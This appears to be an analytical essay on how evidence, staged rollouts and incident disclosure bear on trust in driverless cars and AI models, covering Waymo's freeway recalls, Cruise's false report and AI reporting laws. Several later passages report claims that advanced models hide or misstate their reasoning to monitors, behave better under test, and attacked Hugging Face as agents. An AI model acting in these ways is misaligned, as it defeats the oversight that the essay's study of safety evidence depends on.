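Suppose an assessor has studied a driverless car's design and tests, and is 90% confident that its death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The belief leaves open where in the safe range that 90% lies, and what the rate is if the car misses the goal. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% exactly at a tenth of the human rate, where safe cars have the most deaths, and the other 10% just above the human rate, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one. If *θ* is the initial confidence, *a* is the target rate and *b* is the human rate, then after *m* miles without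 a death the assessor can be confident that the car is no worse than human drivers to the degree

*θe*^(−*am*) / [*θe*^(−*am*) + (1 − *θ*)*e*^(−*bm*)].

With a human rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence reaches 95% after about 75 million miles without a death. One who starts at 50% needs about 297 million miles, and one who starts at 10% needs about 519 million. Under the rule of three, the figure is 273 million regardless of starting confidence. Good engineering evidence can therefore replace many miles of driving, but an assessor with serious doubts should require more miles than the rule gives.

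The judgment then depends on whether the initial confidence is justified. Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes that had happened between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to react. That is a good reason to expect fewer deaths. However, Waymo ran the simulation itself and sells the rides. The simulation also covers only crashes that humans had already had, so it cannot reveal a mistake that no human driver would make.

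The first death can also reduce the assessor's confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver to zero. If the assessor has said only that the rate is *at most* a tenth of the human rate, it could still be zero. A car with a rate of zero could never be in a fatal crash, so after one death the least favourable prior puts the whole 90% on a rate that the death has ruled out. The assessor has not allowed for other drivers, who will sometimes crash into even a perfect robotaxi. Adding a minimum rate to account for this keeps confidence from falling to zero, though a death still lowers it.

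### When a hard limit would cost lives

Human drivers kill people too, so a hard limit on deaths could keep a car that saves lives overall off the road. If driverless cars replaced every human driver and halved the number of traffic deaths, they would save about 18,000 Americans a year, but they would also kill some people who would otherwise have lived. A rule against any car that ever causes a death would protect those people but let many more die. Waymo makes a related argument, citing a study by the research institute RAND that modelled releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than humans. In the model, releasing them early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

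This is a good argument against limits based only on the deaths a machine causes. A limit can instead be based on how total deaths with the machine compare with total deaths without it. A car that halves the total would then pass, even if it caused some of the remaining deaths.

But the RAND result assumes that the cars are safer, and for deaths that is still uncertain. Waymo's fatal crash record is compatible with a large improvement and also with a rate somewhat worse than the national average. People can die because a regulator allows a dangerous car or delays a safe one. A regulator that demanded proof of fewer deaths before allowing any large fleet would never get it, because only a large fleet can drive enough miles to provide that proof. Regulators therefore have to rely partly on injuries, simulations and near misses, and can keep the fleet small enough to limit the harm if this evidence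 turns out to be misleading.

Two other considerations can justify a stricter limit than a count of deaths would. First, it can matter who dies. Many people would object to a system that saved 100 drunk drivers but killed 50 children at bus stops, even though it saved lives overall. Second, cars with the same software can all fail together. A faulty update could reach thousands of them overnight, and the average number of deaths per mile so far would not reflect this risk. A separate limit on how many cars can receive an untested change at once would address it without keeping a safer car off the road.

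The objection is weaker for many AI agents. An agent that deletes one company's database usually saves other companies time, not their databases. A firm can reasonably decide that no amount of saved time justifies a 1% chance of losing its records, and reject Agent A for that reason alone. Medical chatbots are closer to the cars, because some of their users have no doctor to ask. A fair limit on dangerous answers would depend on what happens to those people when they get no advice.

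## Releasing an AI system in stages

A developer that cannot prove its system safe in advance can still control how many people use it while evidence comes in. In a staged rollout, the developer releases the system to successively larger groups, or under successively harder conditions, and decides between stages whether to go on. The argument for doing this has three premises:

1. A small stage limits harm, because a faulty system can hurt fewer people.
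2. A small stage reveals failures while there is still time to fix them.
3. A failure in a small stage damages trust less than the same failure after a full release, so it is less likely to define the system in the public's mind.

All three are plausible, but each depends on conditions that real rollouts often don't meet.

### What a clean first stage proves

Suppose a system fails severely in 1 of 10,000 uses, but its developer doesn't know this and plans stages of 1,000, 30,000 and 1,000,000 uses. The expected number of severe failures in a stage of *n* uses is 0.0001*n*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

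| Stage | Uses | Expected severe failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 0.1 | About 10% |
| Second | 30,000 | 3 | About 95% |
| Third | 1,000,000 | 100 | Nearly 100% |

The first stage will pass without a severe failure about nine times in ten, even though the same system would fail severely about 100 times in the third stage. Someone who starts with even odds between this system and one that never fails severely should be only about 52% confident that they have the safe one after a first stage with no severe failures. If the second stage has none either, they should be about 96% confident.

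The first stage is still worth having because it reveals common faults after relatively few uses. A system that fails severely in 1 of 100 uses would almost certainly do so at least once in 1,000.

Whether a first stage without severe failures justifies moving to a second depends on how much harm the second could do. By the rule of three, 1,000 uses without a severe failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a second stage of 30,000 uses would bring 90 severe failures. More generally, the rate after *n* uses without a failure could be as high as 3/*n*, so a next stage *k* times as large could bring 3*k* failures. A developer that triples the number of uses each time keeps this figure at nine, but needs seven steps instead of two to get from 1,000 uses to a million. The developer can take larger steps if other evidence makes such a high rate unlikely, or if the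 failures are mild enough to accept.

If the developer stops at the end of any stage that had a severe failure and then removes the fault, the three-stage plan leads to about seven severe failures on average, compared with 100 if the developer releases the system to everyone at once. More than half of that average of seven comes from the one case in 22 in which, by luck, neither early stage has a severe failure.

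These benefits exist only because it takes time to notice a failure and stop the system. If the developer could switch the system off the moment it first failed severely, there would be only one severe failure, however many people were using it. But suppose the system is used a million times a week and the developer needs two days to confirm a report. About 29 more severe failures would be expected in those two days, compared with less than one at 30,000 uses a week.

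Somebody also has to report the failure. If users report only one severe failure in ten, the chance of at least one report during the second stage falls from 95% to 26%. A developer of a medical chatbot could therefore finish a stage of 30,000 uses without complaints and still know very little about how often the chatbot gave dangerous advice.

### Early users and later versions

Early users are rarely a random sample. When Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, people who had opted in to new features got them first, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). In Dallas, Waymo carried nearly 150,000 riders, all from a list of people who had asked to ride, before it let the general public hail a car.

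Who the early users are matters less for a robotaxi than for a chatbot. An enthusiast and a sceptic who take the same trip at the same time test the car in the same way, although the enthusiast may complain less. With a chatbot, the users create the difficult conditions. A company's employees and keenest customers probably include few lonely 13-year-olds, so months of successful use by them would be weak evidence of how the system responds to one.

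The developer will also change the system between stages, often because of what it learned. Suppose the first two stages gave 31,000 uses without a severe failure, which puts an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the rate of such failures. If an update is so extensive that the old record should count only a tenth as much, the developer has the equivalent of 3,100 uses without a severe failure, and the bound rises to about 1 in 1,000. The developer may have good reason to think the new version is safer, but that reason comes from understanding the change rather than from the record.

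### Whether an early failure stays small

The premise about trust is the weakest of the three. The Uber crash in Tempe happened during testing, about the earliest stage possible on public roads, yet fear of self-driving cars rose across the United States afterwards. Releasing a system to only a few people reduces the number of failures, but not the number of people who hear about each one, and only those few people experience the successes.

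In the trust-updating model, an early failure also lowers trust more than a later one because the system has a shorter record. However, Chen's games with language models showed no consistent effect of timing.

A developer can influence what people expect, though. Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher, told Sataua that robotaxi companies would earn more trust if they were open about limitations, such as the need for remote staff to help cars in trouble, instead of treating the technology as finished. This fits the dot-counting experiment, in which people learned more from errors when the AI had been overconfident. But someone outside the trial who sees only a video of a car driving into roadworks may not know or care what stage the release was at.

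### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo moved gradually from city streets to freeways. It first tested with a specialist in the car. In January 2024 it announced that employees would start riding without one on freeways around Phoenix (Waymo, *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing*, 2024). It opened freeway rides to the public 22 months later in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and later added Miami and Austin. By the time of the public launch, it had driven millions of freeway miles, according to Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025).

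Regulators controlled some of the steps. In *Advice Letter 0004*, for example, Waymo asked California's utilities commission to approve a new passenger safety plan after the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had enlarged the area where the company's cars could operate.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, lists six events in Phoenix on April 11 and 19, 2026, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked planned closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

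Waymo took its cars off freeways again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began installing new software on June 16. It began resuming freeway operations on June 25, and Sataua reports that freeway rides for passengers returned gradually from late July.

The fix did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. On November 5, three cars drove into a construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles deliberately holding back traffic, and a video of it spread widely.

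On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the company stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day. Waymo kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel. At the end of November it recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, over the closed lanes. It had no permanent fix yet, so the cars stayed off freeways.

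The stages did limit harm, in that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents, but this was partly luck. Eleven entries into closed lanes without a collision are compatible with a true rate of almost one collision in every four entries, and people may be working on foot in those lanes.

The stages were less successful at revealing the fault in time. It still reached the public after millions of freeway miles with employees and guests, perhaps because a car can drive a long way without meeting a closed lane, which makes miles a poor measure of experience with construction zones. The trials also aren't independent, because cars with the same software may all make the same mistake at the same closure. Engineers therefore learn little more from seven such cars than from one, even though seven times as many people are at risk.

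The summer's return to freeways was also a new stage, with new software, and should have had its own test. Suppose Waymo wanted to show that its cars mistakenly enter fewer than 1 in 100 of the closures they encounter. It would need about 300 varied encounters without a mistake, however many miles that took. Specialists behind the wheel could supervise these encounters safely, but Waymo would need to count every necessary takeover as a failure.

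### Did the boundary contain the damage?

Waymo kept its cars running on city streets, and the DMV likewise restricted only freeway driving. Waymo had introduced freeway rides as a separate service, so both could stop them without shutting down everything else. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 metropolitan areas with driverless rides, only five of which had freeway service.

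So the boundary contained the disruption. It is less clear whether it also contained the loss of trust, because total rides are a poor measure of trust. To find out, researchers would have to survey the same people about city and freeway rides separately, before and after an incident.

City riders also have some reason to take the freeway incidents seriously. Waymo's other recall on the same day, for which it already had a software fix, covered cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Police direct traffic on city streets too, so this problem is not specific to freeways. Judging the freeway and city services separately is justified only to the extent that their failures have separate causes.

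Some boundaries are also easier to enforce than others. A car can avoid freeways by following a map, but floods are harder to avoid because they move. In the spring, after cars drove into floodwater, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, this interim remedy had reached every affected vehicle by April 20. SFist (2026) reports that a month later Waymo had to suspend all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and flooding. A developer that wants to exclude medical advice from a chatbot faces a similar problem, because a conversation about tiredness can turn into one about stopping a heart drug without crossing any obvious line.

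### Releasing language models in stages

OpenAI made staged release well known in AI with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it first published only a much smaller version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

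These stages differed in the size of the model rather than the number of users, since anyone could download each version. That made them a weak test of the full model, which might be useful for fraud even if the smaller ones were not. OpenAI also couldn't undo a release, because a developer can switch off a service but can't recall files from other people's computers. OpenAI controlled the schedule only as long as nobody else could build the same model, and two graduate students released their own version of the full model that August.

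The limited releases of 2026 instead restrict who can use a model. In April, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, describes the aim as giving the software industry time to prepare. Companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software had priority, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the programme was later extended to about 150 more organisations.

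In June, Anthropic released a successor at two levels of access, called Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. Everyone could use Fable 5, but its safeguards passed questions on some risky topics to a weaker model. Anthropic deliberately made these safeguards strict and expected them to catch some harmless requests, although they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A small group of security defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, without some of these safeguards. By November, other organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

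The April stage was mainly meant to give defenders a head start, a reason for staged release that is separate from the three premises. The stage can succeed even if nobody learns anything new about the model, as long as defenders fix flaws before attackers get a comparable tool.

A stage like this is a weak test for misuse because the developer chose users who were unlikely to misuse the model. A year without an attack by vetted security teams is little evidence of what criminals would do. The general release of Fable is better evidence about the safeguards, since anyone can try to get round them. Evidence from one release does apply to the other when the fault lies in the model itself, so if Mythos deletes a partner's files without permission, Fable's users have reason to worry too.

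### Keeping the strongest models internal

Some Anthropic and OpenAI employees want release to stop at the first stage, internal use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest models can be safely released. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use or stop training new ones. Some think the problem can be fixed.

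OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of the models. It also said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security.

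Anthropic is right that the argument for small stages has a gap. Small stages limit harm that grows with the number of users, such as harm from bad medical advice. But a single copy of a model that can break into other companies' computers may do great damage before it has any customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on unreleased models. Internal use may also involve riskier work than public use, such as AI research with access to the company's own systems.

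This means that internal use needs limits of its own, which might be on what the model can access rather than on who can talk to it. It is not an argument for releasing the models, because a model that is dangerous inside the company could be more dangerous with millions of users, some of them malicious.

The employees' concerns also give reason to doubt that small stages reveal failures. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it to the people monitoring them. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a stage without failures is mainly evidence of how it behaves in tests. In the three-stage example, every use had the same chance of failure. But if the chance is 1 in 10,000 in ordinary use and zero under observation, even a million observed uses would produce no failures.

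Keeping models internal also leaves the public with little evidence to judge them by. Outsiders would learn of the models' achievements from the company and of their failures from leaks, and neither source gives a complete record. Outside evaluators could help, but only if they can examine how the company uses its models internally as well as the models it plans to sell.

### Rules fixed in advance

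After a failure, a developer has good reasons to carry on, because customers are waiting and the next stage may already be on sale. It can also easily treat each incident as an exception. According to Potter, Waymo called its freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", although they followed two earlier series in Phoenix and the Bay Area. A rule written before the stage begins makes it harder to treat a failure as an exception and carry on, because the developer must then explain to the public or a regulator why it is departing from the rule.

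Choosing how strict to make the rule involves a trade-off. The table shows how often systems with different failure rates would pass a stage of 30,000 uses if every severe failure is discovered.

| True rate of severe failure | Passes if no failures allowed | Passes if one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% | Nearly 100% |

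Allowing no failures stops 95% of the most dangerous systems, but it also holds back about a quarter of systems that are ten times safer. Allowing one failure lets most of those safer systems through, but also a fifth of the most dangerous ones. The stricter rule is usually worth the delay when failures kill people, but probably not when they only damage a spreadsheet.

A rule also has to cover repeated attempts. Suppose a developer fails the strict test, makes an update that doesn't fix the fault, and starts a new stage. A system that fails severely in 1 of 10,000 uses has a 5% chance of passing each time, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A regulator should ask for the full history of attempts and an explanation of how the latest update removed the cause of the failure.

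Pausing a service requires less evidence than withdrawing it, because a pause is easier to reverse. Near misses are a sensible reason to pause. A rule to pause freeway service after a second car entered a closed lane would have halted it well before November 11. Withdrawal makes sense when the cause of a problem is unknown, or when the problem returns after a fix, as it did with the construction zones.

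The condition for a system's return matters as much as the trigger for its withdrawal. The DMV wants Waymo to show that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but Potter reports no timeline for the DMV's decision. "Reliably" could mean handling 99 closures out of 100 correctly, or 9,999 out of 10,000, and demonstrating the second rate would take a hundred times as many encounters. Publishing the required rate would let outsiders check whether the system had met it.

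No list of triggers can anticipate every failure, so someone also needs the authority to stop a rollout for reasons not on the list. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that combine fixed requirements with discretion. Companies must meet safety criteria to get a permit and report more data. If a car enters an area that officials have closed for an emergency, the DMV may restrict or suspend the permit, depending on the circumstances.

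### Does a pause cost trust or earn it?

A pause gives people reason to doubt the system, because the developer thinks something may be wrong with it. But it also gives them reason to trust the developer, who is giving up revenue to find out. An admission that hurts the speaker is more believable than a reassurance for the same reason.

Vaccines provide the best-known examples. In April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine after six reports of a rare, severe blood clot among more than 6.8 million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who thought the vaccine was safe fell from about half to under 40% as the pause began. A month earlier, Germany, France, Italy and Spain had suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine over similar reports, while Britain kept using it. YouGov found that confidence in AstraZeneca's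 vaccine fell in all four countries but hardly changed in Britain.

The pauses seem to have reduced trust, but people learned of the clots and the pauses at about the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects using polls. Britain is an imperfect comparison, because the vaccine was developed at Oxford and millions of Britons had already received it without trouble. Some loss of confidence was also justified, since the vaccines did have a rare, dangerous side effect.

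More importantly, these polls measured trust in the vaccines, not in the agencies that paused them. An agency might accept less trust in one product in return for more trust in its judgment about the next. A fair assessment would compare the pause with what would have happened if the agency had continued using the vaccine and the public had learned of the risk later, but no poll can observe that.

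Waymo's pause in November is also hard to interpret. Waymo had no choice in California, but the DMV had no authority over freeways in Phoenix, Miami or Austin. Waymo stopped there voluntarily and deserves some credit, although it may also have wanted to avoid bans in other states. A pause under a rule announced beforehand might build more trust than a forced pause or one chosen at the time, because people can see it as the policy working rather than as a sudden alarm. White and Eiser's finding that good policies build more trust than single good events suggests this. To test it, researchers could describe the same incident to everyone, vary whether the company carried on, paused by choice or paused under a published rule, and measure trust in the system and the company separately.

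### The case against going slowly

Delaying a release also leads to injuries if the new system is safer than what people use now. By Waymo's count, its cars are in 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If a cautious schedule postpones 10 million miles of city driving, and people drive those miles themselves, there will be about 31 more injury crashes. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the new software has a dangerous fault. In terms of injury crashes alone, the delay is worthwhile only if that fault would have caused more than 310 of them before Waymo stopped it. A fault in thousands of cars might cause that many, but a fault confined to one unusual junction would not.

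The same calculation isn't possible for freeways, because Waymo's safety comparison excludes them. The clearest drawback of delaying freeway service was longer trips. Lee (2025), in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*, describes a 2023 race across Phoenix in which a Tesla covered 21 miles in about 26 minutes by freeway, while a Waymo kept to city streets and took nearly 55. An extra half hour is a modest inconvenience if it avoids crashes at freeway speed. But for a security team left off the list for Mythos Preview, delay could mean that a serious flaw stays in its software for months.

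A slow rollout also leaves fewer people with good experiences to set against bad news. Most Americans have never ridden in a driverless car, so they judge the cars by what they hear. How many people gain experience depends on who gets the rides in each stage, as well as on how quickly the rollout grows. A stage of 30,000 rides could consist of 100 rides each for 300 enthusiasts, or one ride each for 30,000 people chosen to resemble the city's population. The second option would let 100 times as many people see for themselves how the cars drive, with the same number of trips.

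## Disclosing incidents

People who have never used an AI system learn about its failures from the developer, a regulator or the press. A developer that reports a failure gives them one more bad event to consider. If the developer keeps quiet, they may never find out, but if they do, they learn about both the failure and the concealment. Proven concealment is much stronger evidence of dishonesty than an ordinary fault.

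Suppose a developer would lose 10 points of trust by admitting a failure and 30 by getting caught hiding it. It would then lose less trust on average by hiding the failure, as long as the chance of discovery is below one in three. But the chance of getting caught at least once rises with each failure it hides. If each has a 10% chance of coming out, hiding ten gives a 65% chance that at least one will, and people will then wonder what else the developer hid.

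A developer that cares only about its reputation will therefore be honest only if concealment does enough extra damage, or if outsiders are likely enough to discover it. (The calculation ignores the users, who go on relying on a faulty system until somebody tells them.)

### Open and closed failures

White and Eiser measured how much extra damage concealment does to trust. They asked 64 people to read about eight events at a nuclear power station and say how each would change their trust in the managers. The managers were either right or wrong about whether there was a danger, and either open with the public or not. Their errors were either misses, where they treated a real danger as safe, or false alarms, where they acted on a danger that did not exist.

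On a scale from −3 to +3, the open events raised trust by 0.22 on average and the closed ones lowered it by 0.80. Whether the managers were right made no significant difference (−0.19 when they were right and −0.39 when they were wrong). Caution mattered more, with trust rising by 0.37 when managers assumed there was a danger. Eiser and White report a fall of 1.96 when managers assumed there was none, but this is probably a misprint, since their other averages imply a fall of about 0.95.

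The most surprising result is that trust rose when managers shut the plant down and warned local residents because of a false alarm from a faulty warning system. It rose more than when they openly reported a real danger. Trust did not fall when managers evacuated staff over a false alarm without telling the neighbours. A concealed miss damaged trust by far the most. The damage was much smaller when managers admitted a miss, even though they had ignored corrosion in a storage tank and caused a toxic release.

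Openness therefore limited the damage to trust from a serious failure, but it didn't leave trust higher than before. Everyone who judged the concealment had been told about the miss, so the study measured how much concealment damages trust after it is discovered. It can't show that honesty is better for a company that expects never to be found out.

Participants also judged imaginary events, one at a time. Eiser and White expect that people would tolerate one false alarm but not several in a row, and that they might react differently when the risk isn't technological, as when a police officer shoots an innocent suspect. An AI developer that withdrew a model over a suspected fault and then found nothing wrong might gain trust the first time, but by the fifth time users would reasonably conclude that the developer couldn't tell a fault from a false alarm.

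In a follow-up study, one doctor's miss lowered trust in doctors in general, though by less than it lowered trust in that doctor. If the same is true of AI companies, each has a reason to want its rivals to handle dangers well, and to support rules that apply to all of them.

### Announcing your own bad news

Other experiments compare bad news that people disclose about themselves with the same news from someone else. Lawyers call disclosing it yourself "stealing thunder". In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) had mock jurors hear damaging evidence from either the side it hurt or the opposing side. The evidence did less damage when the side it hurt brought it up first.

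Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found something similar for companies in *Stealing Thunder*. Readers found a company more credible if it announced its own crisis than if someone else did, and those who found it more credible thought the crisis less severe. But in *Stormy Weather* (2003), Arpan and Pompper found that journalists were also more interested in the story when the organisation disclosed the crisis first. So disclosure can soften each reader's reaction while bringing the news to more readers, and its overall effect on trust could be positive or negative.

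The advantage also depends on why people think the company spoke up. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) report in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* that it disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the admission was a tactic. That is a sensible reaction. An admission made the day before a newspaper publishes the story is weak evidence of honesty, because a dishonest company would make it too.

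These experiments compare two ways bad news can come out but, like the nuclear study, do not cover cases where it stays hidden.

### What happened when hospitals admitted errors

Hospitals have tried disclosure with patients who had suffered real harm. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared the years before and after the change. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75, and legal costs also fell.

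This is good evidence that admitting errors need not lead to many more lawsuits, but weaker evidence that it prevents them, because claims were falling across Michigan for part of that time. A later study that compared four Massachusetts hospitals with others found more modest results. Some of the four had fewer new claims or lower defence costs than their earlier trends predicted, and none did worse.

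Both programmes combined disclosure with offers of money, and the money may matter a lot. Many US states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, hoping that more apologies would mean fewer lawsuits. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that these laws made little difference to surgeons' risk of being sued and increased the risk for other doctors. An apology can alert a patient to an error they would not otherwise have noticed, and if it comes without an offer of compensation, suing may be their only way to get any.

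Lawsuits are a poor measure of trust, since a patient may sue a doctor they still respect or leave one without suing. For *Health Plan Members' Views About Disclosure of Medical Errors*, Mazor, Simon and colleagues (2004) asked people to imagine that a doctor had harmed them by mistake. Full disclosure increased their trust and made them less likely to say they would change doctors, but it made them less likely to say they would seek legal advice in only one of the situations described.

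The effect on safety is the hardest to establish. When a hospital in Chicago introduced a similar programme, staff filed nearly twice as many incident reports and claims fell by about half, according to *The "Seven Pillars" Response to Patient Safety Incidents* (Lambert, Centomani and colleagues, 2016). More reports give a hospital more chances to fix problems, but they don't prove that it injured fewer patients.

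Disclosure is harder for AI developers than for hospitals. A hospital knows which patient it harmed and can talk to the family in private. The developer of a chatbot usually doesn't know who acted on a dangerous answer, so it can't offer those people compensation and has to tell everyone about the incident, including people who were never at risk and lawyers looking for clients.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

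On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (Local News Matters, 2024). The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. She was critically injured.

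The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what Cruise told NHTSA. In a video call the morning after the crash, Cruise employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical difficulties stopped the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the report had to cover events after the crash as well as before it. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but never corrected the report, and it omitted the dragging again in another report ten days after the crash.

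NHTSA had the evidence within a day, but Cruise withheld a plain statement of what it contained. California's DMV said Cruise had shown it only the first part of the video and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the whole video.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company soon halted operations everywhere. Its chief executive resigned in November. By January 2024 the Justice Department was investigating, and Liedtke (2024) wrote that the collision had derailed General Motors' self-driving ambitions. In September 2024 NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for not fully reporting the crash, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In November Cruise admitted to filing a false record with intent to influence the investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine,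 a safety compliance programme and annual reports to prosecutors, who can revive the charge if it breaks the agreement within three years. In December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

### Was it the crash or the report?

Both federal fines were for Cruise's reporting rather than the crash, but $2 million was trivial for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing its permits did Cruise far more harm. The DMV said it suspended them both because the cars were not safe for the public and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

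The DMV let Cruise keep driving for three weeks after the crash and suspended it after learning about the dragging. But by the DMV's account, it learned at the same time that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging, so either discovery could have prompted the suspension.

Comparisons with other crashes help a little in separating the damage done by Cruise's crash from the damage done by its false report. Arizona suspended Uber's testing about a week after the death in Tempe, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Uber had not been caught filing a false report, so a severe crash can do this much damage alone. Waymo kept operating after the Dallas crash of August 2026, which began much as Cruise's did, but Waymo's car did not then drag anyone along the street as Cruise's had.

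The Cruise car was at fault for the dragging, and Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. The DMV would probably have suspended Cruise even if the company had fully disclosed the dragging, but the omission most likely made the suspension longer. Regulators rely on a company's own reports to judge whether a fix works, and the omission gave the DMV a reason to doubt Cruise's. Ironically, a full report would also have recorded that a human driver caused the first impact.

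The case is better evidence about regulators' trust than about the public's, which did not visibly drop in AAA's surveys. It also suggests that a company that has already hidden something can still benefit from correcting it, since prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings and parting with the employees responsible.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

The rule that Cruise broke was written for crashes. Four sets of rules have now been written for AI incidents more generally, two in the European Union, one in California and one in New York, but not all of them have taken effect.

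| Rule | What developers must report | To whom | How fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty to publish reports |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty to publish reports |
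| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The office's annual reports |

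The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Under Article 73, a developer may meet the reporting deadline with an incomplete report and finish it later. It must also investigate the incident, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

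Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it has little to act on yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, left that date alone but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Until then it is hard to see which systems Article 73 covers. Even afterwards, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, the requirements will apply to stand-alone systems already on the market only if somebody substantially modifies them. (Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.)

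The duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, as the National Law Review notes. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Developers must report incidents whether or not they sign the code, and the AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026.

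SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts even if nobody is injured, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes no reporting duty yet because it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

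### An incident that tests the definitions

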